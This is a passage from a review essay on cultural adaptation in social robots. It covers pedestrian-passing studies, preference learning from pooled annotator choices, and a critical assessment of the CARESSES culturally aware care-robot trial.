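*Bi-cultural Investigation of Collisions in Social Navigation* (Xiao, Mead and Mirsky, 2023) describes two hypothetical cases, neither of them tested: an American robot struggles through an Israeli crowd that comes closer than it predicts, and an Israeli robot seems too aggressive in America. The study measured 245 encounters between pedestrians and members of the research team, 145 in a university hallway in the United States and 100 on a pavement at a university in Israel.

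The team member walked towards an oncoming pedestrian and moved to the left or right about a metre before they met. The team member looked towards the side they were moving to in some encounters and towards the opposite side in others. The researchers recorded a "full conflict" if the two people gently bumped into each other, and a "partial conflict" if they brushed past each other or had to swerve abruptly.

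Full conflicts occurred in about 2% of the American encounters and 38% of the Israeli ones, a difference too large for chance to explain. Misleading looks raised the Israeli rate from 23% to 54%, but it was already much higher than the American rate when people looked where they were going.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that Israelis are less averse to contact. But they compared a hallway with a pavement, which may have differed in width, crowding and walking speed. Different team members also did the walking in each country, and someone who swerves later will cause more bumps. The researchers didn't ask pedestrians whether they minded being bumped, and people who often bump into one another on a narrow pavement may dislike it as much as anyone. People may also react differently to being bumped by a robot than by a student.

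The figures for partial conflicts in Israel are unreliable because two sets of results for the same 100 encounters disagree. The results for where the team member looked imply partial conflicts in about 13% of encounters, while the results for which way they moved imply about 45%. The figures for full conflicts agree, so the main comparison is unaffected.

In the American hallway, moving to the left led to some kind of conflict 46% of the time, compared with 31% for moving to the right. Xiao and colleagues call this difference significant, although on these numbers chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 16. The difference fits the rightward habit at the American sites in ACME. In Israel, people bumped into the team member about equally often on either side. Israelis drive on the right, so the side people drive on may not always predict the side they walk on.

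The researchers plan to use these findings as adjustable settings in a navigation program that adapts to culture. The study is evidence about how people pass each other, so the settings would still need testing on people who meet a robot.

### Putting the same people in a hurry

Even within one country, differences in how people behave may change which controller works best. In *PopNavShift* (2026), Tan, Zheng and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, 600 invented descriptions of people and asked how each person would react to a robot in eight situations. A program turned the answers into settings for simulated pedestrians, such as how fast they walked, how much room they left and how readily they gave way.

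The researchers compared three ways for a robot to avoid people. One swerved when a collision was close, one pulled aside early and waited, and one expected the robot and the person to each do part of the avoiding. To measure the burden on pedestrians, they ran each scene with and without the robot and calculated how much longer people took when it was there.

They then changed only one detail about 202 of the invented people, giving them all a deadline. This reversed 22.4% of the comparisons between two controllers on average pedestrian delay, 23.9% on the delay suffered by the worst-affected tenth, and only 8.6% on the robot's own travel time. On average, the deadline reduced the delay caused by two of the controllers and increased the delay caused by the one that pulled aside and waited.

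The contrast between pedestrians and robots may arise partly because the pedestrian delays were closer together. Average delays for the three controllers ranged only from 0.65 to 1.25 seconds, while robot travel times ranged from 22.9 to 28.4 seconds, so a smaller change could reorder the delays. The researchers treated delays as tied only if they were within 0.02 seconds of each other, so some of the reversals would be too small for anyone to notice. The reversal rate also depended heavily on how the simulation modeled pedestrian movement. In a smaller set of scenes, average-delay rankings reversed 10.5% of the time with one model and 35.2% with another.

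Tan and colleagues say that their invented populations don't represent real cultures, which is why the result is useful here. If a deadline alone can change which controller is best, a difference in rankings between two cities isn't good evidence of a difference between cultures. Whatever the reason, participants in Michigan worked faster than those in Toulouse, finishing each round in 184 seconds on average compared with 226.

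### Keeping the street the same

Virtual reality can remove some of these complications. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) used data from 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who had crossed a virtual street on foot, wearing headsets. The cars travelled at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. Participants in Japan were more cautious and chose larger gaps.

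Zhang and colleagues trained models on each country's data and tested them on the other's. This is a much cleaner test of transfer than the one with ACME, because the road, the traffic and the method of measurement are the same for both countries. But the street may not be equally familiar to both groups. In the paper's example of traffic, the nearer cars come from the left, as they do in Germany, whereas in Japan they come from the right. If the Tokyo participants also faced German-style traffic, they could have been more careful than they would be on a Japanese street.

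The study concerns cars, but a similar one could use a robot in a virtual corridor. Participants in each country would meet the same robot, moving at the same speed in the same crowd, and then rate it. Researchers could switch the side on which the robot passes and tell half the participants to hurry, then compare the effects of these two changes with the effect of nationality.

Developers may not need to train a separate model for each place. *SoGuDiff* (Schaible, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a navigation program that lets an operator adjust, after training, how closely a robot passes people, which side it yields to and how much it defers to groups. The researchers demonstrated different settings on a real robot. Passing distance is harder to choose than passing side. An operator can watch which side people use in a particular corridor, but watching them pass one another doesn't show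 how much room they want from a robot.

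## What happens when several groups' preferences are pooled

To learn how much room people want from a robot, researchers can show them two possible movements and ask which they prefer. Preference learning uses many such answers to train the robot. When the answers come from several groups, the usual method still fits a single scoring rule to all the answers, and the robot follows that rule with everybody.

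### From comparisons to a moving robot

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent navigation system trained this way:

1. The researchers took camera images from the Texas dataset SCAND. For each image they prepared four paths: the one the robot had taken, two copies rotated to the left and right, and a longer or shorter path towards whichever side an annotator (a person who labels data) thought the robot should favour.
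2. Annotators saw two paths drawn on the image and chose the safer or more appropriate one. Four paths make six pairs.
3. A neural network learned to give each path a score, called its reward, that would predict these choices.
4. The policy, which is the program that chooses the robot's movements, then learned to produce paths with high rewards. A penalty kept it from straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

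The third step uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers path a to path b is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

If the rewards are equal, the chance that a is chosen is 50%. If a's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

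The method did well on the researchers' own measures. They tried it on three navigation programs and compared them with versions trained to copy the recorded paths. On average, the new versions planned 53% fewer paths that came within a robot's width of an obstacle. The reward also matched the annotators' choices on 83% of comparisons from recordings kept out of training. But the same small group of annotators labelled all the recordings, so this doesn't show how well the reward would match other people's choices.

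### Who supplies the labels

Two of eight annotators labelled each scene. The dataset has 1,127,520 comparisons, six for each of its 187,920 images. The two annotators agreed 79.3% of the time. The paper doesn't give the annotators' nationalities or first languages, so nobody can use it to check whether annotators from different places chose differently.

A million labels from eight people give a very precise picture of those eight people's judgments but little information about anyone else's. The annotators also looked through the robot's camera and judged safety and progress as well as how the robot treated people nearby. They didn't say how close they would want it to pass them. Their answers about which side to favour could also have reflected a habit of keeping left or right.

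Other teams use similarly small groups. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of videos for each of two tasks, in which a robot pressed a button or opened a door. The participants were anonymous and the researchers collected no personal data, which protects their privacy but makes it impossible to study their backgrounds later. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers supplied the human labels.

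Some robots learn "preferences" that no person expressed. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used written rules to label 2,000 pairs of movements through a simulated crowd. The rules ranked avoiding a collision first and progress towards the goal second. Coming dangerously close to pedestrians changed only the strength of the label, so the movement that made more progress was preferred even if it brought the robot closer to people. The labels therefore reflect the designers' judgement instead of annotators' habits.

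Language models aren't a good substitute for varied annotators either, because their labels would make people seem more alike than they are. For *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 100 people answered a Chinese-language questionnaire about what a companion robot should do at home. On average, only 51.5% of those who answered about a situation chose the most popular action. The researchers also asked seven language models, each playing 16 personalities. With equal numbers of answers, people chose an average of 4.7 different actions per situation, while the models averaged between 2.1 and 3.5.

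### A robot for people who prefer 65 cm and 85 cm

Suppose one group's ideal distance from a robot is 65 cm and another's is 85 cm, the two settings Eresha and colleagues used for their Naos. (Their participants didn't clearly divide this way, so this is only an illustration.) The second group supplies 90% of the labels. For each person, the reward falls with the square of the distance from their ideal:

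R(d) = −0.001 × (d − ideal)²

Someone who prefers 85 cm gives a robot at 85 cm a reward of 0 and a robot at 65 cm a reward of −0.4. Under the logistic formula, this person would choose 85 cm only about 60% of the time. Someone from the other group would choose 65 cm about 60% of the time.

For near ties, the logistic curve is almost straight. Pooling people's choices therefore has nearly the same effect as averaging their rewards:

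0.1 × −0.001(d − 65)² + 0.9 × −0.001(d − 85)² = −0.001(d − 83)² − 0.036

The pooled reward is highest at 83 cm, the weighted average of the two groups' ideal distances. A robot that stops there is 2 cm from the larger group's ideal and 18 cm from the smaller group's. Because the reward falls with the square of the error, the smaller group bears 90% of the total loss, although it supplied 10% of the labels.

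The smaller group can lose even this 2 cm of influence if people choose more decisively. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the usual method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. If everyone always chooses the distance nearer their ideal, and the pairs cover distances from 45 to 105 cm evenly, 85 cm has the highest Borda count, as it would without the smaller group.

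The same thing happens if the robot can choose only between 65 and 85 cm. With near ties, the pooled share of choices for 85 cm is:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

The reward for 85 cm is therefore higher, so a policy that maximises reward always picks 85 cm. It doesn't stop at 65 cm for 42% of people, or even for the 10% who would prefer that distance.

### Why more labels in the same proportions don't help

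The 58% has a margin of error of about three percentage points with 1,000 labels and about a tenth of a point with a million. More labels make it more certain that 85 cm wins the pooled vote, but the robot still picks 85 cm for everyone.

The pooled figure also doesn't show that there are two groups. If everyone slightly preferred 85 cm, with a reward difference of 0.32, they would also choose it 58% of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found a related problem in reward models for chatbots, which favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

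More labels may not even identify the option with the highest average reward. Suppose 90% of people prefer 85 cm by 0.3 and the other 10% prefer 65 cm by 4, perhaps because they are hard of hearing and can't follow the robot from farther away. If one person's unit of reward counts the same as another's, 65 cm is better on average:

0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.13

But the first group chooses 85 cm about 57% of the time and the second about 2% of the time, so 85 cm still gets 52% of the pooled choices. Someone who prefers 65 cm very strongly can't choose it more than 100% of the time, so the pooled choices reflect little of that strength.

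Asking the same people the same question again can recover the average reward. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times each person must compare the same pair before that average can be estimated correctly. The number of repeats grows only slowly as the options' average rewards get closer together. In the example, repeated questions would show that a few people choose 65 cm 98% of the time while the rest are nearly indifferent. Adding more people who each answer once wouldn't show this, however many were added. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that hidden types of annotator can't be identified from pairwise choices alone, and that rankings of at least three options are needed.

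### Telling the model who is in front of it

If the model receives each person's group as an input, it can fit a separate reward for each group, one peaking at 65 cm and the other at 85 cm. The smaller group's estimate will be less certain because it has fewer labels, but partial pooling can reduce that uncertainty.

How much it helps to use each group's average depends on how much people within each group vary. Suppose ideal distances within each group have a standard deviation of 23 cm, about the spread in where Eresha and colleagues' participants stood. Compared with stopping at 83 cm for everybody, using each group's average would reduce the average loss by only about 6% overall, but by 38% for the smaller group. Most of the loss would remain even for the smaller group, because people within a group differ.

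A robot can detect language more easily than nationality, but an "Arabic" setting would treat Saudis and Egyptians alike, and the robot may have to choose a distance before anyone speaks.

A third possibility is to use the person's own earlier choices. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) and *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) both present methods that infer a new user's preferences from a few comparisons, though mainly for language models.

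A few comparisons aren't enough if they are near ties. In the example, the model starts with odds of nine to one that a new person prefers 85 cm. Each choice of 65 cm multiplies the odds that the person prefers 65 cm by about 1.5, and each choice of 85 cm divides them by the same amount. Someone who prefers 65 cm has to choose it six more times than 85 cm to overcome the starting odds, which would take about 30 comparisons on average. The delay is less serious because people care least about near ties. With a reward difference of 2, about three comparisons would be enough.

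### Three reasons why preferences may fail to transfer

A model trained on one group may suit another badly because the two groups want different things, use rating scales differently, or met the robot in different situations. These problems need different solutions, so researchers should not treat them all as cultural preferences.

Pairwise choices avoid some of the trouble with scales, because nobody has to decide what counts as a 5 out of 7. But people can still answer in different ways. *CHOP* left out comparisons that annotators marked "no preference" or "both bad", so a group that often gave those answers would have less influence on the reward. Aiyer and Shao's method also assumes that a given difference in reward makes everyone equally likely to choose the higher-reward option. If one group answers more erratically, the method will wrongly treat its preferences as weaker.

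People may also judge risk differently. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulated a robot among pedestrians whose movements were uncertain. Some simulated users weighed outcomes by their actual probabilities, while others distorted the probabilities, as people often do. The learned rewards led to better decisions when the model matched how the user made choices.

Differences in situation can produce labels that look like a cultural difference. Suppose everybody wants 85 cm in an open hall but accepts 65 cm in a narrow corridor, and researchers record one group in halls and the other in corridors. A model given nationality as an input will learn a different distance for each group and be wrong when either group enters the other kind of space, whereas a model given the width of the space will be right for both. The robot can differ too, as in Stratton and colleagues'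 controller ratings from Michigan and Toulouse, which came from people who had met different robots.

Even a change in what annotators see can affect their answers. In *Teaching a Robot Where to Park*, Bryant, Etiene and colleagues asked people to judge where a robot should wait in a home. The judgements differed notably depending on whether people saw detailed 3D images or the robot's 2D maps.

An experiment could separate the three causes by running the same robot at the same speed in two countries, each with a wide corridor and a narrow one built to the same plans. Each participant would stop the robot when it came too close, then repeatedly choose between approaches that ended at 65 and 85 cm, and then rate each approach. The table shows the results to expect if only one cause applies.

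| Cause | Stopping distance in the same corridor | Choices between 65 and 85 cm | Ratings of the same approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wishes | Differs between countries | Differ | Differ |
| Different use of scales | Same | Same | Differ |
| Different situations | Same, but changes with the corridor | Same | Same |

The participants should also rate an approach that stops at the distance they chose. If people in one country give their own ideal a 5 and people in the other give theirs a 6, the two groups probably use the scale differently. About 22 people per country would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20 cm difference in stopping distance, if individuals vary as much as in the 2013 experiment. Detecting a 10 cm difference would take about 85 people per country.

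"Different wishes" may reflect what people would like or what they think is proper. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about both their own choice and the social norm. The robot experiment could do the same. Someone who likes 65 cm but thinks 85 cm is polite might want the robot to come closer at home than in front of colleagues.

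### Whether personal adaptation makes groups unnecessary

A robot that learns what each person wants may not need to know which group they belong to. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a person can ask the robot to keep clear of them. A language model turns the request into a written rule, which can depend on context such as the room and the lighting. Another step converts the rules into weights for goals such as speed and distance from people, so the robot can change its behaviour without retraining. The robot can learn more from such a request than from dozens of comparisons that end in near ties, and the person can read the rule and correct it.

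Learning separately for each person, though, leaves little data to learn from in each case. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared one reward for everybody, a separate reward for each user, and a few rewards shared by users with similar preferences. Each of the 30 users labelled 50 or 100 short movements of a simulated walking or running robot as good or bad. Three or five shared rewards gave the best results, on average and for the worst-off 30% of users.

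The users were computer scripts, as is common in this field, and people are less consistent. When Xu and colleagues repeated a question to their participants, only 43 of 99 chose the same action again. Kim and colleagues added errors to the scripts' labels and got broadly similar results, but they haven't tested the method on people.

The result supports using groups, but not necessarily cultural ones. The program grouped users by their labels, so people from different countries could share a reward and neighbours could have different ones. Once the robot has some labels from a person, this is probably better than grouping by nationality.

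A person's history doesn't help at the first encounter, when the robot has none. Sethuraman and colleagues' robot also needs a request before it can add a personal rule. Until it has some history, a robot using a model trained on the pooled labels in the example will stop at 83 cm, or at 85 cm if it has only two options. As with greetings, this matters most for a robot that may meet each person only once. It can watch for people who step back, but they do so only after it has come too close.

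## A care robot that starts from national customs and learns from the person

A robot that learns each person's preferences needs some way to behave before it has learned them. The CARESSES project (Culture-Aware Robots and Environmental Sensor Systems for Elderly Support) tried to use knowledge about the person's cultural group as a starting point. It began in January 2017 with about €2.1 million from the European Commission and 60 million yen from the Japanese government, according to *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017). Engineers worked with specialists in transcultural nursing, which studies how patients' cultures affect their care. The project used Pepper, a robot about 1.2 m tall.

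### Calculating a distance from a country's score

An early method from the project used Hofstede's scores for individualism to set how far a robot stands from someone during conversation. In *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic*, Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues (2018) sorted the scores of 110 countries into two overlapping clusters, low and high. Fuzzy logic lets a country belong partly to each. One rule told the robot to stand close if individualism is low, and the other told it to stand far away if individualism is high. The program blended the two rules according to how strongly the country belonged to each cluster. The same method could in principle set a robot's volume or choose its gestures, but the researchers worked it out only for distance.

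The program gave 69.9 cm for the Arab countries' average score of 38 and 100.7 cm for Germany's score of 67. Bruno and colleagues say this agrees with the averages of about 66 and 86 cm in Eresha and colleagues' experiment. The order is the same, but the experiment can't confirm the rule because it was one of the rule's two sources. The German figure is also about 15 cm too large, and the gap between the groups is about 31 cm, compared with about 20 cm in the experiment.

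The researchers then added a rule that men keep more distance than women. This gave 87.5 cm for an Arab man and 84.7 cm for a German woman, so sex now mattered slightly more than nationality. The rule came from a 1982 study of human conversation, but in Sorokowska and colleagues' much larger survey, women preferred slightly more distance than men did. A robot using the rule would stop about 24 cm closer to women than to men, though women may well want it farther away.

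Individualism is a doubtful starting point too, because the same survey found no significant link between collectivism and distance.

### From nurses' guidelines to probabilities

The project's main system relied on written guidelines instead. *Encoding Guidelines for a Culturally Competent Robot for Elderly Care* (Sgorbissa, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2018) describes how nursing researchers wrote out everyday situations and what a robot should do in each. They still drew partly on Hofstede's work, and they revised the guidelines after comments from roboticists and visits to care homes.

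Each guideline lists a situation, a cultural group, something to do or talk about, and how likely that action or topic is to suit a member of the group. For example, Pepper should nod up and down with English people but move its head from side to side with Indians. In the afternoon, it might ask an Indian resident about Hindi films or an English woman about bridge and book clubs. It should ask residents of every group for permission before entering a bedroom.

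*Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues, 2019) describes how to turn these guidelines into a knowledge base with three layers. The first lists every concept the robot might need for any culture, such as a namaste, a tatami mat or green tea. The second gives each concept a probability for each cultural group, and the third records what the robot learns about the individual. The researchers rarely had exact statistics, so they used five probability levels: very low (0.05), low (0.1), medium (0.2), high (0.4) and very high (0.7).

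On this scale, a "high" probability is still below one half. Sgorbissa and colleagues rate the probability that an Indian person likes Bollywood films as high, and call this reasonable to assume. If "high" means 0.4, the assumption will be wrong more often than right. Whether the person likes Bollywood films may still be the best opening question, but the robot shouldn't assume the answer is yes.

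When several greetings are possible, the robot uses the one with the highest probability. It chooses its approach distance in the same way, and can then ask, "Is it ok if I stand this close to you?" In *Culturally aware Planning and Execution of Robot Actions*, Khaliq, Köckemann and colleagues (2018) connected the knowledge base to the program that plans Pepper's movements. They demonstrated it with three personas: John (English), Kabir (Indian) and Kenji (Japanese). Some customs also add conditions to the robot's plan. In many Asian cultures it is rude to hand something over with one hand, so the planner has to make sure that the robot's other hand is free.

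### How the robot revises a greeting

The robot updates its estimates with a Bayesian network, which calculates how each answer changes the other probabilities. Suppose Leela moves into a care home and says she identifies with Indian culture. The robot gives her an 80% chance of having typically Indian preferences and a 10% chance each of having English or Japanese ones. Bruno and colleagues used the same split in a test with other nationalities. The probabilities below are made up, but they use the researchers' levels.

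| Preference | Indian | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a namaste | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Likes a wave | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Likes being called by first name | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

The chance that Leela likes a namaste is therefore:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 57%

This is higher than for a wave, so Pepper presses its palms together, bows slightly and asks whether she likes to be greeted this way. She says no. Someone with Indian preferences would say this 30% of the time and someone with English or Japanese ones 95% of the time, so the chance that hers are Indian falls to:

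(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 56%

The robot then asks about waving, and she says yes.

| Stage | Indian preferences | English preferences | Likes a namaste | Likes a wave | Likes first name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 10% | 57% | 16% | 12% |
| After "no" to a namaste | 56% | 22% | 0% | 23% | 19% |
| After "yes" to a wave | 24% | 67% | 0% | 100% | 48% |

Two answers correct the greeting, but they also quadruple the robot's estimate of the probability that Leela wants it to use her first name, which she never mentioned. The network is built on the assumption that people's preferences come in national sets, so a woman who waves like an English person probably has other English habits. If Leela likes waving but expects younger people to address her formally, her answers have made the robot more likely to offend her. Bruno and colleagues also tried a version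 in which a "no" leaves a 20% chance that the preference is present, which would make these changes smaller.

One of the project's scripted scenes shows the danger. Pepper sees that Mrs Chakrabarti is wearing a sari and greets her with a namaste. She tells it her full name, and it calls her Purnima. She looks annoyed, because many older Indians find being called by their first names offensive. The robot apologises and calls her "Auntie". The scene is meant to show a robot recovering from a mistake, but the robot could have avoided the mistake by asking what she would like to be called.

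### Whether the starting guess saves questions

Bruno and colleagues tested the method on 124 Italians' and 35 Germans' answers to an online questionnaire. Its 122 questions covered eating, sport, holidays and dealing with other people. A computer replayed each person's answers and counted how many questions different methods would have required to find everything the person said yes to.

The best-performing version found half of these preferences with less than half as many questions as asking in random order. It needed fewer questions partly because it skipped those that an earlier answer seemed to settle, such as what people had for breakfast when they had said they didn't usually eat it. But people aren't always consistent, and skipping questions this way missed at least one preference for about two thirds of the Italians and three quarters of the Germans.

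Asking questions in random order is a weak comparison because it wastes questions on things that hardly any Italian or German does, such as celebrating the Japanese emperor's birthday. A version that started with equal chances of Italian, German and Japanese preferences is a better test of the value of knowing someone's nationality. That version also did clearly better than random order. Starting from the right nationality helped more with Italians than with Germans, many of whom had lived in Italy. For Germans still living there, starting from Italian customs generally worked better than starting from German ones.

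The method can put a long list of questions in a sensible order, and where people live may be as useful a clue as their nationality. The test didn't involve a robot, and it can't show whether people would mind being asked the questions.

### The trial in care homes

In 2019, the researchers took the system to eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, randomly assigned residents to three groups:

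- The experimental robot knew which culture the resident identified with and used the knowledge base for that group.
- The control robot had a smaller, general knowledge base and didn't know the resident's culture. It might bow to an English person and ask about sumo wrestling.
- The remaining residents received their usual care without a robot.

Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours each over two weeks, including a training session. They could talk with it, play games, listen to music or call relatives. They weren't told which version they had. Both versions began to learn from the resident in the second week, but only the experimental one used an answer on one subject to revise its guesses about other subjects.

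*The CARESSES study protocol* by Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) set a target of 45 residents, 15 from each culture. Thirty-three finished the trial: 15 English, 15 Indian and three Japanese. Their average age was 82. The Indian residents lived in England and used the robot in English, so the trial mostly compared people living in the same country.

The researchers measured health with a questionnaire called the SF-36, on which 100 is the best score. They scored loneliness from 8 (least lonely) to 32 (most lonely). Residents with a robot also rated its cultural competence from 0 to 28, after one week and again after two. The table shows the average first and last scores.

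| Measure | Experimental robot (12 people) | Control robot (11) | No robot (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Overall mental health | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
| Loneliness | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |
| Robot's cultural competence | 20.8 → 22.4 | 19.5 → 21.3 | – |

After adjustment for starting scores, residents with the experimental robot ended with significantly better emotional wellbeing than those without a robot (p = .019), as did the two robot groups combined (p = .031). Loneliness and physical health did not differ significantly.

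About 70% of the gap between the experimental group and the group without a robot came from a decline in the group without one. The standard deviation of that group's wellbeing scores also rose from 13 to 30, so a few residents may have had a very bad fortnight. The researchers acknowledge that some may have been disappointed that others got a robot. The experimental group's own improvement in emotional wellbeing wasn't significant, and its overall mental health score rose by less than one point, although the University of Bedfordshire's press release, *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people*, reports a "significant improvement" in users' mental health.

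The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 12 outcomes in each of these comparisons. If the outcomes were independent and robots had no effect, at least one would be significant about 46% of the time. Health measures tend to rise and fall together, so the real figure is lower, but p = .019 is still modest evidence.

None of this shows that cultural knowledge helped, because a robot without it could also have kept people company. Testing that requires comparing the two robots, and the researchers report no significant difference in wellbeing between the people who used each one. According to the article's text, the difference in overall mental health came close to significance (p = .065), but its table lists that result under the comparison of the experimental robot with no robot.

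Residents didn't clearly notice the cultural knowledge either. The experimental robot's final rating for cultural competence was 1.1 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points lower to 4 points higher. The knowledge may have made little difference, or residents may have rated both robots generously. The groups were so small that a difference had to be very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

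Even if the experimental robot had clearly done better, the reason would have been hard to identify. Its knowledge base was both larger and better matched to the resident, so it may have done better because it had more to talk about. A better control would have been a robot with an equally large knowledge base written for a different group.

*Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) said the project aimed to build a first prototype, which would need further evaluation before anyone drew definite conclusions. The trial fits that description, showing that frail older people can use such a robot for two weeks and that most of those who start will finish.

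### What differed between the robots

The trial mainly varied conversation. The robots chose different topics and suggested music, videos and games to match. They could also open with different gestures, such as a wave or a bow.

Pepper's distance from the resident wasn't set by culture. Researchers placed the robot within about 90 cm of the resident, who could then say how near it should be. For safety, it then stayed in place for the whole session and only turned to face the person. The researchers didn't plan to measure the distances chosen, although the 23 participants came from three cultural groups.

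Pepper couldn't give physical help, and the researchers didn't compare kinds of touch. They also didn't plan for the robots to differ in deference. Both robots had the same functions, including turning away and looking at the floor to give residents privacy. The trial therefore can't show whether the knowledge base's approach distances suit anyone, or whether residents from different cultures want a robot to be more or less deferential.

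### The charge of stereotyping

Critics object to starting from a national culture at all. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri argue that this approach ignores subcultures, hides differences within a culture and excludes refugees and stateless people. In *Does cultural robotics need culture?*, Mansouri and Taylor (2023) also criticise roboticists for generally equating culture with nationality.

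Some of the CARESSES material is open to this criticism. In another scripted scene, Mr Miller says he likes fixing machines and has worked in manufacturing all his life. Pepper asks which job was the most interesting. The researchers attribute this choice of question to Britain's "pragmatic" orientation, but anyone who had been listening would ask it.

The researchers reply that group knowledge is only a first guess. Khaliq and colleagues accept that relying on national information risks prejudice, but say the robot avoids it by gradually replacing the group's profile with the individual's. Bruno and colleagues add that a stereotype treats what is true of most people as true of everyone, whereas their knowledge base allows for unlikely options. For example, an elderly Englishwoman probably doesn't sleep on a tatami, but the robot can accept that she does. The later paper *Diversity-aware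 social robots meet people* (2022) likewise describes the network as linking what is true of a group to what may or may not be true of someone who identifies with it.

This is a good answer to the objection that the robot judges people only by their nationality. It's also fairer to ask residents which culture they identify with, as the trial did, than to guess from a sari. But the answer depends on the robot revising its cultural assumptions in response to what residents tell it. In the trial, the experimental robot didn't do so during the first week, which covered three of the six sessions.

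Revision can also replace one stereotype with another. If an English resident said he liked sumo, the experimental robot would guess that he might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture. As with Leela's first name, the robot would be drawing a possibly false conclusion from a true fact.

Knowledge about a resident's group can help Pepper choose among hundreds of conversation topics, and if it asks about cricket and the resident hates it, they can move on to something else. A wrong guess about names, touch or distance is more serious because it can insult or frighten the resident, and there are few enough of these questions to ask directly. Before the trial, researchers met each resident who would get a robot and collected their name, age and relatives' contact details. They could have asked then how the resident wanted to be addressed and whether the robot might offer a hand.

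## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The CARESSES trial couldn't show that a robot's cultural knowledge helped anyone. Other attempts to match robots to people's cultures have had mixed results, and two experiments in Lim and colleagues' review suggest opposite conclusions.

In Doha, Makatchev and colleagues tested Hala, a robot receptionist with a screen for a head, on 13 native Arabic speakers and 17 native speakers of American English. Hala could look like a member of either group or like a machine, and could greet people or disagree with them in a more Arab or more American way. The researchers found no evidence that participants favoured a robot resembling their own group.

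Trovato and colleagues had 20 Dutch people meet a German robot and a Japanese one in simulated video calls. The participants strongly preferred the German robot, mostly because it was easier to understand.

The table compares these experiments with the trial and 13 other studies.

| Study | Groups | People | Robot | What researchers measured | Did the expected difference appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
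| Eresha and colleagues, first study | Arabs, Germans | 24 | Physical | Where people stood and placed robots | Yes for their own distance, no for the gap between robots |
| Eresha and colleagues, second study | Arabs, Germans | 24 | Physical | Preferred stopping distance | No |
| Joosse and colleagues | US, Argentina, China | 181 | Pictures | Ratings of an approach | Yes for China, no for Argentina |
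| *My Telepresence, My Culture?* | US, India | 774 | Simulation | Distance that operators kept | Yes |
| Trovato and colleagues, first greeting study | Egypt, Japan | 61 | Video | Preference and discomfort | Yes |
| Trovato and colleagues, Dutch study | Netherlands | 20 | Video | Preference for a German or Japanese robot | Yes |
| Ren and Belpaeme | China, Belgium, unspecified | 90 | Written descriptions | Recognition and approval of touch | Yes, more clearly for recognition |
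| Rau, Li and Li | China, Germany | 32 | Physical | Response to hints | Yes |
| Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010) | China, US | 320 | Physical | Changes of decision after hints | Yes |
| Salem and colleagues | Arabic and English speakers in Qatar | 92 | Physical | Response to an apology | Partly |
| Andrist and colleagues, first study | Lebanon, US | 96 | Physical | Credibility of skilful speech | Yes |
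| Makatchev and colleagues | Arabic and English speakers in Doha | 30 | Physical | Response to a robot like oneself | No |
| Fischer and Depka Prondzinska | Denmark, Germany, Poland | 236 | Video | Ratings of praise and criticism | Only for Polish praise |
| Zeng and colleagues | Germany, Japan | 345 | Picture | Acceptance of cleaning robots | Only a small difference |
| Stratton and colleagues | US, France | 80 | Physical | Discomfort near a moving robot | A difference, but the robots also differed |
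| Papadopoulos and colleagues | English, Indian, Japanese | 33 | Physical | Wellbeing with and without cultural knowledge | No |

The studies with physical robots had a median of 33 participants, compared with 181 for the studies that used screens or text, and only Wang and colleagues tested a physical robot with more than 100 people. The evidence is therefore thinnest for situations where a robot could crowd or touch someone.

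Most of the studies recorded people's reactions to one short encounter with a robot. Lim and colleagues point out that people learn to get along with others despite large cultural differences, and may do the same with robots. If so, some of the differences in the table could fade after a few weeks of living with a robot.

### How often Hall's division failed

Eresha et al. and Joosse et al. used the idea of contact cultures to make five predictions about distance. Two were correct, one about where Arabs and Germans stood and one about China. The prediction about China contradicted Hall's list, so only the one about Arabs and Germans was both correct and consistent with the list.

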